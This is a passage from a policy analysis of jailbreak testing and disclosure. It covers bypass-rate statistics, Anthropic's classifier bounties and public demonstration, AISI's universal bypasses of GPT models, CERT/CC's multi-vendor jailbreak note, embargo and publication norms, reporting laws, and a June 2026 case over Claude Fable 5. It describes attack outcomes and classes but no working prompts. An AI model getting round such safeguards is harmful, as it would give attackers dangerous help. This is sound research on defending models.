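| 30 | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The last column shows the worst-case rate consistent with the test results, and the true rate may be far lower. The same arithmetic applies to claims like Anthropic's that its repaired Fable 5 classifier blocks a technique in over 99% of cases. The technique could still succeed in just under 1% of cases.

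Real attempts are not independent. If Example Labs tests 10 wordings 30 times each, a wording that the classifier caught the first time will probably fail again, so the 300 attempts provide less information than 300 different ones would. A standard approximation for the equivalent number of independent attempts is *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*), where *n* is the total number of attempts, *m* is the number of repeats for each wording and *ρ* is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 attempts are equivalent to about 19 independent ones, and the true bypass rate could be as high as 14% even if every attempt failed. The correlation is an assumption here, because testers can't estimate it from a test in which every attempt failed. They should therefore try many different wordings and repeat each only a few times.

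An attacker learns from each refusal, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. After the first success, the attacker can reuse or share the prompt. Account bans lower the overall chance of success, since a person who triggers the classifier 50 times may be banned before the hundredth attempt. The 63% figure shows how quickly small chances add up, but it doesn't predict how any particular attacker will do.

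OpenAI's test of its models' own resistance to bypasses partly accounts for persistent attackers. It gives the attacker a budget and reports the defender's worst-case success rate, which generally falls as the budget grows. This is more informative than an average over single attempts. However, the test leaves out the production classifiers, and OpenAI treats the results as "directional rather than definitive". UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that helps decide how many attempts to make, by continuing a test where the estimates are uncertain and stopping where they are precise.

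### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

Most of the public evidence about how long a defence survives comes from Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported the launch of the company's bounty for universal bypasses on 8 August. Sharma and colleagues later described a two-month campaign with HackerOne against an early version of Constitutional Classifiers. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active. Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report for finding one technique that got detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

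None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unprotected model. Nine answered more than six at that standard, but at full detail no report answered more than five. The paper's "over 3,000 hours" is a conservative estimate, since the central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The system refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which weakens the result. The campaign showed that a very strict classifier can resist universal bypasses, but it left open whether a usable one could.

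The best reports succeeded mostly by exploiting flaws in the automated scoring, for example with very long answers that collected points for tangential detail. The questions also varied widely in difficulty, with more than 30 reports getting an answer to the easiest and only four to the hardest. A retest using only the hardest question would make the same classifier look far stronger.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, was disappointed that the goal was a single universal bypass, because a bypass that answered only some of the questions would still expose worrying gaps. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice building a weapon needs reliable help with almost every step. If a project has ten steps and the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6% (assuming the steps are independent, which is doubtful).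 This argument is reasonable for long biological projects, but Willison's objection is much stronger for cyberattacks, where one answer may be enough.

On 3 February 2025, Anthropic opened a public demonstration in which anyone could try to get its system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 chat interactions. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their four techniques universal and another borderline, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

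The testers' job was easier than a real attacker's because the classifiers stayed the same throughout, whereas a developer defending a real product could have repaired them as attacks came in. Participants could also use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could not do. The grader refused to mark about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning it would have changed 0.26% of the outcomes. Because only four people cleared every level, even a few wrong marks could have mattered, so Anthropic regraded the submissions of the two people who had stopped one question short.

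Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes another invitation-only round that ran until 18 May, after which participants moved on to the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4.

### The January 2026 result

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says of the redesigned system that "no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak". The paper by Cunningham and colleagues supports this. It puts the effort at 1,736 hours, which they estimated from usage logs, and reports one "high-risk" bypass, meaning one that answered more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The same paper gives results for three earlier designs:

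| System | Attempts | High-risk bypasses | Per 1,000 attempts | Answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 4, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 1, after 100 hours |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | None in the bounty; outside experts found some |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | None |

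According to a footnote, nobody in the bounty found a universal bypass of the third design, but expert testers outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty can therefore miss a universal bypass that exists. The footnote doesn't cover the final system, which uses a different first stage. According to the paper's acknowledgements, UK AISI, its US counterpart CAISI and FAR.AI also tested various versions, but the paper doesn't give their individual results.

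The numbers are too small to establish that the falling rates reflect steady progress. If the final system had been as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk bypasses on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the third design's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 1.7 on average, so finding one is no evidence of improvement. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The testers averaged about 114 attempts an hour, and many of those must have been small changes to the same idea.

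The campaigns also differed in ways that could affect the rates. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers practice questions with marking schemes, raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid relatively less for techniques that answered only a few questions. Most of these changes should have made universal bypasses easier or more rewarding to find, so the final system's result is more impressive than the raw count suggests. However, the changes can't be used to adjust the rates precisely.

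### What the AI Security Institute found

AISI has had more success than the bounty hunters. Davies (2025), an AISI researcher, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the institute had found bypasses in every leading system it tested. Bypassing safeguards against biological misuse took about five hours, compared with ten minutes for some other harmful content. The time needed to bypass some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. Davies attributes the increase to work on safeguards, since more capable models were hardly any more resistant.

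UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to bypass the safeguards of two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. This is probably the same comparison as the one between ten minutes and seven hours, a 42-fold difference, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. The institute has also described an automated technique that produces universal bypasses of the best-defended systems, which may make figures based on human effort less useful.

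In 2026 the institute tested the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute's universal bypass worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. The bypass took six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

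GPT-5.6 Sol followed in July with what OpenAI called its most robust safeguards yet. OpenAI had used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal bypasses. According to the security vendor Penligent's summary of the system card, the institute still found universal cyber bypasses in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. These bypasses seemed to leave the model's skill at offensive security intact. This matters because some bypasses make a model's answers much worse. In one test by Cunningham and colleagues, Claude Opus 4's score on hard science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one technique and to 49% under another.

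### Whether anyone published a retest

OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after the institute's report, but The Decoder reports that the institute couldn't verify the final setup because the version it received had a configuration problem. The only independent result the public has from that exercise is therefore for the safeguards before they were repaired. This is an ordinary mishap, and a good reason to check before a retest that the tester has the same version as customers.

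OpenAI says it reproduces, mitigates and retests GPT-5.6 bypasses as people report them. According to Penligent, OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks found before release, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones. A statement that OpenAI mitigated the attacks doesn't show whether it blocked the techniques or only the examples. A retest with a stated number of attempts, a set of new variants and a false-positive rate would be more useful.

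Anthropic's January paper comes closer to a published retest. It describes weaknesses in the older classifiers, a redesign meant to remove them, and new searches for bypasses by paid testers. But it doesn't separately report how many of the 13 earlier high-risk bypasses still worked on the final system. Anthropic could easily publish that number without revealing anything about the techniques.

### Why the hours are hard to compare

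The institute's six hours are the time that successful testers spent on one bypass, while Anthropic's 1,736 are everyone's time, including that of people who found nothing. The two figures therefore don't show that one defence is almost 300 times stronger. A closer counterpart to the six hours is the 30 hours it took to find the one high-risk bypass in Anthropic's campaign, though that figure is self-reported and the bypass wasn't universal. Averaging only the successful searches always makes a defence look weaker than dividing all the hours by the number of successes, and a developer can choose whichever figure it prefers.

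The testers also had access that few criminals could match. For its 2025 work on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some defences so the institute could test others separately. Work that took an institute team six hours might therefore take an outsider weeks. But criminals have no deadline, and only one of them has to succeed and share the method.

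Money affects what testers look for and when they stop. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their testers were paid as soon as an answer was half as detailed as an unprotected model's, which gave the testers little reason to look for anything more powerful. In the public demonstration, Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day, and the first people cleared all eight levels on the sixth. The prizes may have attracted better testers or more effort, or the successful participants may have needed that long anyway.

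A fairer test of a fix would give the same testers both the old and new versions, unlabeled and in random order, with equal time and pay for each. Differences in the results would then depend much less on who was testing. The developer would have to keep the vulnerable version running in a closed environment for a few weeks, but this would cost far less than the campaigns Anthropic has already paid for.

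## Telling other vendors, governments and the public

After Example Labs repairs Finch 2, the crossword bypass may still work on other companies' models. Somebody has to find out which ones, tell their developers, and decide when to tell the public and in how much detail. Software security has fairly settled customs for these decisions. They suit a hosted model that its developer can repair quickly, but work much less well for a model people have downloaded.

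### Finding and telling the other vendors

When more than two or three companies are involved, a coordinator such as CERT/CC is usually the best choice to notify the other vendors, because it can write to all of them at once and has no model of its own to protect. The finder may be the only person who has tried the bypass on several models, but seldom has a contact at every company and may break another set of usage terms with each test. The first vendor to receive the report has staff who could run the tests, but little reason to have them test a competitor's guardrails.

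It makes sense to send the full input only to companies whose models it works on, and a general description to the rest. If each company that holds the input has a hypothetical 1% chance of leaking it in any month, the chance of a leak during a three-month embargo is about 3% with one company and about 21% (1 − 0.99²⁴) with eight. Whatever the actual rate, the risk grows with both the number of recipients and the length of the embargo, so a coordinator that adds recipients should also try to shorten the embargo.

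Affected vendors should hear about a bypass at about the same time, because a public fix by one can expose the others. Apple had this problem within its own products in 2026. On 28 September, it fixed a flaw in newer iPhones that attackers may already have exploited, but owners of its oldest supported phones waited another four weeks, according to iTnews' *Apple rains on MIE-bypassing iPhone jailbreak parade with iOS update* (2026). Apple controlled both updates, so competing AI companies would find it harder to release fixes together unless somebody gives them a common date.

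### Two bypasses and eight services

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) tried this in spring 2025 with two bypasses reported by David Kuzsmar and Jacob Liddle. According to its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), also known as VU#667211, the first bypass worked on eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second worked on all of these except Meta AI. Each bypass used almost the same wording on every service it affected, which CERT/CC took as a sign of a weakness that many systems share. It rated the bypasses low in severity on their own but thought an attack was more likely because they worked on so many services.

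CERT/CC published the note on 25 April 2025 and last revised it four days later. The vendors had very different amounts of warning:

| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days before publication | Statement in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |
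| Microsoft | No entry, though the note lists Copilot as affected | Unknown | None |

DeepSeek thanked CERT/CC and said the model had made up the supposed internal information in the example. It therefore considered the report a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and promised to keep improving the model's protection. The note records DeepSeek as "Not Affected" by the first bypass, although DeepSeek's statement comes close to conceding that it worked. The form's categories come from software, where a vendor can reasonably say that its product doesn't contain the faulty code. They don't fit well when a vendor acknowledges the behaviour but disputes how it is classified.

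It is hard to tell whether the process fixed anything. According to the note's summary, various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the bypasses, but the note contains only DeepSeek's statement and lists every other vendor's status as "Unknown". It also doesn't report how often the bypasses worked before or after any changes. Some of the companies may well have made fixes without telling CERT/CC, since they had no obligation to respond.

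The case still shows that a coordinator can report a bypass to most of the large developers and publish on time even if they don't reply. But a coordinator that only passes on messages can't say whether a bypass still works, which most readers of the note would want to know. Running each bypass 30 times on each service on the day of publication would have answered that at little cost.

### How long to wait

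Most vendors in that case had 50 days, which is close to CERT/CC's usual limit for software of 45 days from the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days. Under the policy it adopted in 2021, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing technical details if the vendor issues a patch within the 90 days, so that people can install it. Both CERT/CC and Project Zero shorten the wait when attackers are already using the flaw.

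A fixed deadline helps because a vendor that can postpone publication indefinitely has less reason to hurry. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If vendors release patches at a steady rate and would fix half of the secret flaws within 100 days, they would fix half of the public ones within about 40.

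That is good evidence that publicity pressures software vendors. It doesn't show that publishing immediately is best, because attackers also read the disclosure, and the data come from a period when customers had to install most patches themselves. Nobody seems to have done a similar study of guardrails. Such a study would need the dates of report, repair and publication for a few hundred bypasses, which vendors have but don't publish.

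Users of hosted models need early warning less than users of installed software do. A company running a vulnerable mail server can disconnect it or install the patch, so telling the company about the flaw protects it. Someone who chats with Claude can do nothing about a bypass that a stranger uses to get weapon instructions. A software patch can also reveal the flaw to anyone who compares the old and new code, whereas a retrained classifier stays on the vendor's servers. Both differences favour keeping the bypass method secret for longer, but they don't affect whether the public should know that the bypass existed.

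Deciding when the vendor has fixed the bypass is harder, because a repair that stops the reported prompt may not stop its variants. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems, accepts filters, changed instructions to the model and other measures as repairs, and judges them by how well they hold up. If a simple change to the prompt gets past the repair, Mindgard may keep the case open. It will consider giving a vendor more time for retraining if the vendor protects users with temporary measures. Extensions generally last up to 30 days, and Mindgard can renew them while the vendor makes progress.

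These rules are sensible, but the policy is unclear about the deadline. In one place Mindgard sets a limit of 90 days, and in another it says it will publish 30 days after its first report. A vendor that receives a report under this policy should ask for the publication date in writing.

Two deadlines would suit bypasses better than one. Anthropic often repairs its classifiers in one to ten days, so a vendor could reasonably block the reported technique and its close variants within 30 days. The finder could then publish that the bypass existed, but withhold the method until somebody has tested the repair with unseen variants, perhaps for up to 90 days, with extensions for the most dangerous subjects. The exact numbers matter less than keeping the first deadline fixed even if the second is extended.

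### Models that nobody can recall

Some copies of a downloaded model will remain vulnerable to a bypass for as long as people use them, so a strict embargo that lasted until everyone was safe would mean never publishing the bypass.

Publishing the bypass may do little extra harm when it comes to the downloaded model. Anyone who runs a copy can leave out the classifiers and can often train away the refusals with modest effort, so a determined attacker doesn't need the bypass. Companies that built products on the model do need to hear about it, because they rely on guardrails that their customers may now be able to get past. They can add a filter if somebody tells them what to look for.

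The bigger danger is that the bypass also works on more capable hosted models. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) showed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that some bypasses developed on open models also worked on commercial chatbots. They told the companies before publishing. Three years later, Willison still wondered publicly whether Anthropic had ever successfully dealt with that class of attack. A finder who bypasses an open model should therefore test the bypass on the main hosted models, or ask a coordinator to, before deciding that there is nothing left to protect.

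### How much to publish

There are several degrees between silence and posting the prompt:

| What the finder publishes | Who benefits | Main danger | Reasonable timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: the model, the month, the type of harm and the severity | The public and policymakers, who learn how often guardrails fail | Attackers learn that a search can succeed | After a first repair, or at the deadline if the vendor does nothing |
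| Class of technique, in a sentence or two | Other vendors and companies that deploy models | A skilled attacker saves some time | Once the affected vendors have had a chance to respond |
| Method, in enough detail to rebuild the bypass | Researchers who want to check and extend the work | Attackers write new variants | After a retest with unseen variants |
| Full prompt | Anyone who wants to verify the claim | Anyone can copy it | Soon after the repair if the harm is minor; perhaps never for weapons |

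In VU#667211, CERT/CC published the class of each technique but no prompts, which seems about right for bypasses of low severity. The same amount of detail may be harmless for one technique but enough to reproduce another, so a finder can't tell from a draft's length whether it is safe to publish. A useful test is to have a capable colleague who hasn't seen the bypass spend an afternoon trying to reproduce it from the draft, which contains the method if they succeed.

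Software researchers also publish in stages. In October 2026, the security company Calif demonstrated an iPhone jailbreak, which removes Apple's restrictions on the device, at a Paris conference. Apple fixed most of the flaws on 26 October. iTnews reports that Calif hadn't published the technical details. The audience could see that the attack worked without learning how to repeat it. A finder could demonstrate a bypass in the same way, using a harmless request that the model normally refuses.

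An announcement with no demonstration is much harder to assess. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that a person known online as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 shortly after its release. In July, Pliny reportedly announced that he had a universal bypass and was withholding it. Withholding a working bypass from the public is clearly safer than posting it, but if the developer doesn't get it either, the weakness stays open for the next person who finds it, and outsiders can't tell whether the claim is true.

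The finder can support such a claim without releasing the bypass by publishing a cryptographic hash of the prompt, a short string that is easy to calculate from the text but infeasible to reverse. Adding random characters to the prompt before hashing it stops people from guessing a short prompt. If the text comes out later, readers can recalculate the hash and confirm that the finder had the prompt on the earlier date. The hash doesn't show whether the bypass works, so a trusted tester, such as a government institute or a coordinator, would still have to try it and publish a yes or no.

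Some people will publish everything whatever the customs are. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that many finders post their bypasses on X because the alternative is an indefinite non-disclosure agreement. They also warn of what happens when vendors make legal threats or break good-faith promises, citing a researcher who recently published six Microsoft flaws. A vendor can't prevent all such publication, but an agreed publication date gives a finder who wants public credit a reason to wait.

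### Selling early access

0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, sells access to reports it has not yet made public. On 29 October 2026, its *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public entries and 795 hidden ones, so about 10% were open to everyone. Paying customers get what 0DIN advertises as "hundreds of days of early access" to the same reports that vendors use for their repairs.

Early access helps subscribers defend their own products. A bank that runs a customer-service chatbot on another company's model, for example, can test its chatbot against the reported bypasses and add filters without waiting for the model's developer. The subscriptions also help pay for a bounty that accepts bypasses of models from any company, including those with no suitable reporting channel.

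The arrangement also gives 0DIN a financial incentive to delay publication, because customers pay for information that other people don't have and each entry loses value once it is public. "Hundreds of days" is already far longer than the 90 days that Project Zero allows. Any customer could also leak a bypass, and some of the stored techniques evidently still work on new models. In its own tests, 0DIN counted 130 working bypasses of Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 of Opus 4.8, and 11 of Fable 5, though the suspension of Fable 5 cut its testing short. One can't tell from the number of hidden entries how many are unfixed.

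Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which buys software flaws, has a better approach. Its customers get filters that block attacks on an unpublished flaw, but not the details needed to carry out an attack. 0DIN could sell a tested filter, or a service that runs the bypasses against a customer's chatbot and reports only the results. It could also publish the class of technique used in every entry by a fixed date. Until it does, finders who care about publication should ask 0DIN how long their report would stay hidden.

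### Sharing between vendors

Vendors can also tell each other directly. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members then included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. Bypasses count as vulnerabilities. Such an agreement helps mainly by settling in advance who may receive the information and what they may do with it. Otherwise, lawyers at competing companies would have to work this out during an emergency.

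Little is publicly known about how much the members use it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask them to use it heavily and to publish how much they do. They want vendors to share data on bypasses and good ways of repairing them, much as carmakers could share crash data from self-driving cars. Longpre and colleagues noted a lack of evidence of sharing, but that doesn't settle whether vendors share, because private sharing would leave little trace even if it happened every week.

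Competitors can cooperate on safety. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models and published the results. But that was a planned exercise. A vendor that has just received an embarrassing report has reasons not to pass it on, because doing so means admitting to rivals that its own guardrail failed and helps them avoid the same embarrassment.

The Forum could settle the question by publishing three numbers a year: how many bypasses members shared, how many of those worked on at least one other member's model, and the median time from the first report to the last repair. None of these numbers would help an attacker. Even if members used the agreement heavily, it would leave gaps, because DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, whose models were all affected in the CERT/CC case, weren't members when the Forum announced it. The agreement also doesn't help a finder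 who has signed a confidentiality agreement with one vendor and doesn't know whether that vendor has told the others.

### When the law requires a report

The new AI laws mostly require developers to report harm that has happened, so they generally don't cover a bypass that somebody has reported but nobody is known to have misused.

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as a death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious damage to property. A voluntary Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show compliance, adds deadlines from two days for disrupted infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

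The Code may also cover a serious bypass indirectly. Developers that sign it give the AI Office a report on each model, explaining why its risks are acceptable, and promise to update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. If a developer's case for releasing a model depends on guardrails against biological weapons, a universal bypass of those guardrails could well require an update, even if nobody has used it.

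California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The category that best fits a misused bypass is harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. So a murder planned with the help of a bypass might be reportable in Europe but not in California.

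SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models. A company would be taking a legal risk if it knew of an unfixed universal bypass for chemical weapons and advertised that nobody had found one. This ban may matter more for bypasses than the reporting duty, though no court has yet decided how it applies to them.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in 2025 counted a critical failure of technical controls as an incident if it clearly increased the risk of critical harm, so a severe bypass could have qualified. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, so it probably no longer covers a bypass that has done no harm.

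| Law or order | What developers must report | Deadline | A bypass with no known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm | No incident report; possibly an updated model report |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | No report |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incidents, from January 2027 | 72 hours | Probably no report |
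| US Executive Order 14409 | Nothing; participation is voluntary | None | No duty |

Requiring developers to report only bypasses that have caused harm would spare agencies thousands of reports about trivial ones. But governments would then hear about a dangerous bypass only after it had done damage, unless the developer chose to tell them earlier. A narrow duty to report universal bypasses that could help people cause severe harm, even when nobody has misused them, would probably produce a manageable number of reports. It would need an agreed severity scale, because developers could otherwise avoid reporting a bypass by underrating its severity.

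### The US clearinghouse

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 2(d) directed the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with other agencies and willing companies. The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July. Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that it does not require reporting or licensing.

Gold Eagle deals with flaws that AI models discover in ordinary software. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* describes its work as coordinating the discovery, checking and repair of those flaws. A bypass that makes a model write attack code is a problem in the AI model itself, and Gold Eagle has no stated role in repairing it.

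The two subjects share VINCE, the disclosure platform of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. CISA uses Gold Eagle to check incoming reports and remove duplicates. Reports that meet its requirements become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). VINCE also carries VU#667211. If CISA wanted to accept bypasses, it could already send them to several vendors through VINCE, but it would need people who can reproduce and grade them.

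At launch, the government hadn't said which agency would run Gold Eagle day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that experts considered the government's promises overblown, although the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first. Companies that share information also had reason to worry about legal exposure, because core protections under a 2015 law were authorised only until 30 September 2026.

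Separately from the order, Anthropic promised in June 2026 to join the clearinghouse, notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response so that officials can test them. The promise to notify goes further than any of the laws because it covers bypasses that have done no harm. But Anthropic didn't define "significant" or set a deadline for notifying the government, and it can withdraw the promise.

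### An independent clearinghouse or a government process

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a third party to handle bypasses from start to finish. It would accept reports all year, verify reporters' identities, and grade each bypass on a common scale with help from outside experts. It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would then help the finder publish with credit, pay a bounty from a fund financed by participating developers, and release figures on the frequency, severity and repair time of bypasses for each model.

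CNAS proposes giving much of this work to two US agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would run a standing process to receive bypasses, reproduce them with variants, try them on other companies' models and grade them. The agencies would share the results within the government and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet model developers monthly to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

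Under both plans, somebody other than the vendors would check whether a bypass works and where, which would fill the gap that VU#667211 exposed. The plans differ over who controls publication. An independent body could publish when the embargo ended, even if a vendor or an official objected. Under the CNAS plan, the agencies would decide, and it isn't clear whether a researcher who had never signed an agreement would need their approval. In the United States, a rule requiring that approval would face serious constitutional objections.

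The NSA's part in the plan deserves particular caution because the agency collects intelligence abroad as well as protecting American systems, and a bypass of a foreign company's model could be useful for that collection. The US government already has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws it discovers or keep them for its own use. Foreign developers, and researchers who wanted their bypass fixed everywhere, would reasonably ask whether the government might also keep bypasses for its own use. CAISI could receive the reports alone and ask the NSA for technical help in specific cases.

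A government process could also serve political ends. During the dispute over Fable 5, Willison quoted a press report in which a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the solution might be an "attitude fix", so that officials no longer felt dismissed. One anonymous remark is weak evidence of how the government made its decision, but it shows why developers would want the severity grade and the reasons for it in writing before officials restrict a model. CNAS argues for a standing process mainly because it would base such decisions on a reliable assessment, and publishing the assessment would make this much easier to check.

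Either body would attract thieves if it kept a central store of unfixed bypasses, which FLARE-AI avoids doing. The danger would be greatest if the clearinghouse hosted shared datasets for training classifiers, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose, because those would contain many variants of each technique. A clearinghouse that tests bypasses must hold them for a while, but it could encrypt each report so that only the people working on it can read it, delete the prompt once the affected vendors confirm their repairs, and keep only the test results and a hash. Vendors could exchange training data directly with each other.

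Cost is a weaker objection, because developers already pay for the same work several times. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that five developers each receive 200 reports a month and need 100 hours of expert time to grade the serious ones, or 500 hours in total. If half of the serious reports describe bypasses that were reported to all five, a shared body could grade those once and would need about 300 hours. The larger worry is who pays, because a clearinghouse that depends on yearly contributions from the companies it grades may hesitate to publish an unflattering repair time. It would need funding that a company can't withdraw after a bad result, such as an endowment or a multi-year contract that includes public money.

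Neither plan can make a vendor join. A clearinghouse can still send a report to a company that stays out, and can publish the date and the lack of a reply, as CERT/CC did for six companies. That puts some pressure on the company, but its model may remain vulnerable after the bypass is public. The clearinghouse could therefore publish the bypass's existence and severity on schedule and withhold the technique for longer. Customers would then know which vendor had not answered, and a government that wanted to compel a repair would have a record of when the vendor received the warning.

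## A worked case: the June 2026 bypass report on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 Amazon told the US government that its researchers had bypassed the guardrails of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released two days earlier. A day later the government restricted the model so tightly that Anthropic switched it off for everyone. The parties had almost no agreed procedure for reporting, grading, repairing or retesting the bypass. Much of the public account comes from anonymous sources with a stake in the dispute, so it matters who made each claim.

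### From release to directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong guardrails, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to a small number of trusted organisations in Anthropic's Glasswing programme for defensive work. A serious enough bypass of Fable 5 could therefore have given anyone the abilities that Anthropic had reserved for those organisations.

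Government officials had received several notices of Fable 5's release and hadn't objected, a source close to Anthropic said, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Another person close to the company said that the government had helped test the model and approved it, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). CNAS reports, citing Anthropic's own documentation, that the UK's AI Security Institute had bypassed the model's guardrails within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer agent tasks.

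Relations between Anthropic and the government were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic had extended access to the earlier Mythos model to about 50 organisations beyond the 111 the government had approved. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

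Amazon's researchers found their bypass soon after the launch, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day and added that other companies' models worried him too. Herrera and Nolan got this account from two people familiar with Amazon. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) also cites a different account by Politico, whose source said that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning.

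Amazon's public statement fits either version. The company said "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks" and that it doesn't share details of such discussions. GeekWire points out that Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon therefore had a financial reason to play the problem down, which makes it more likely that its concern was sincere, but not that it was correct.

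Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict as well. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without further details. The directive from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States or as an Anthropic employee. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

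Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He relied on a power under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that the Commerce Department had never used, according to an expert quoted by Dawn. Other specialists doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models remotely and never receive a copy.

### How the models came back

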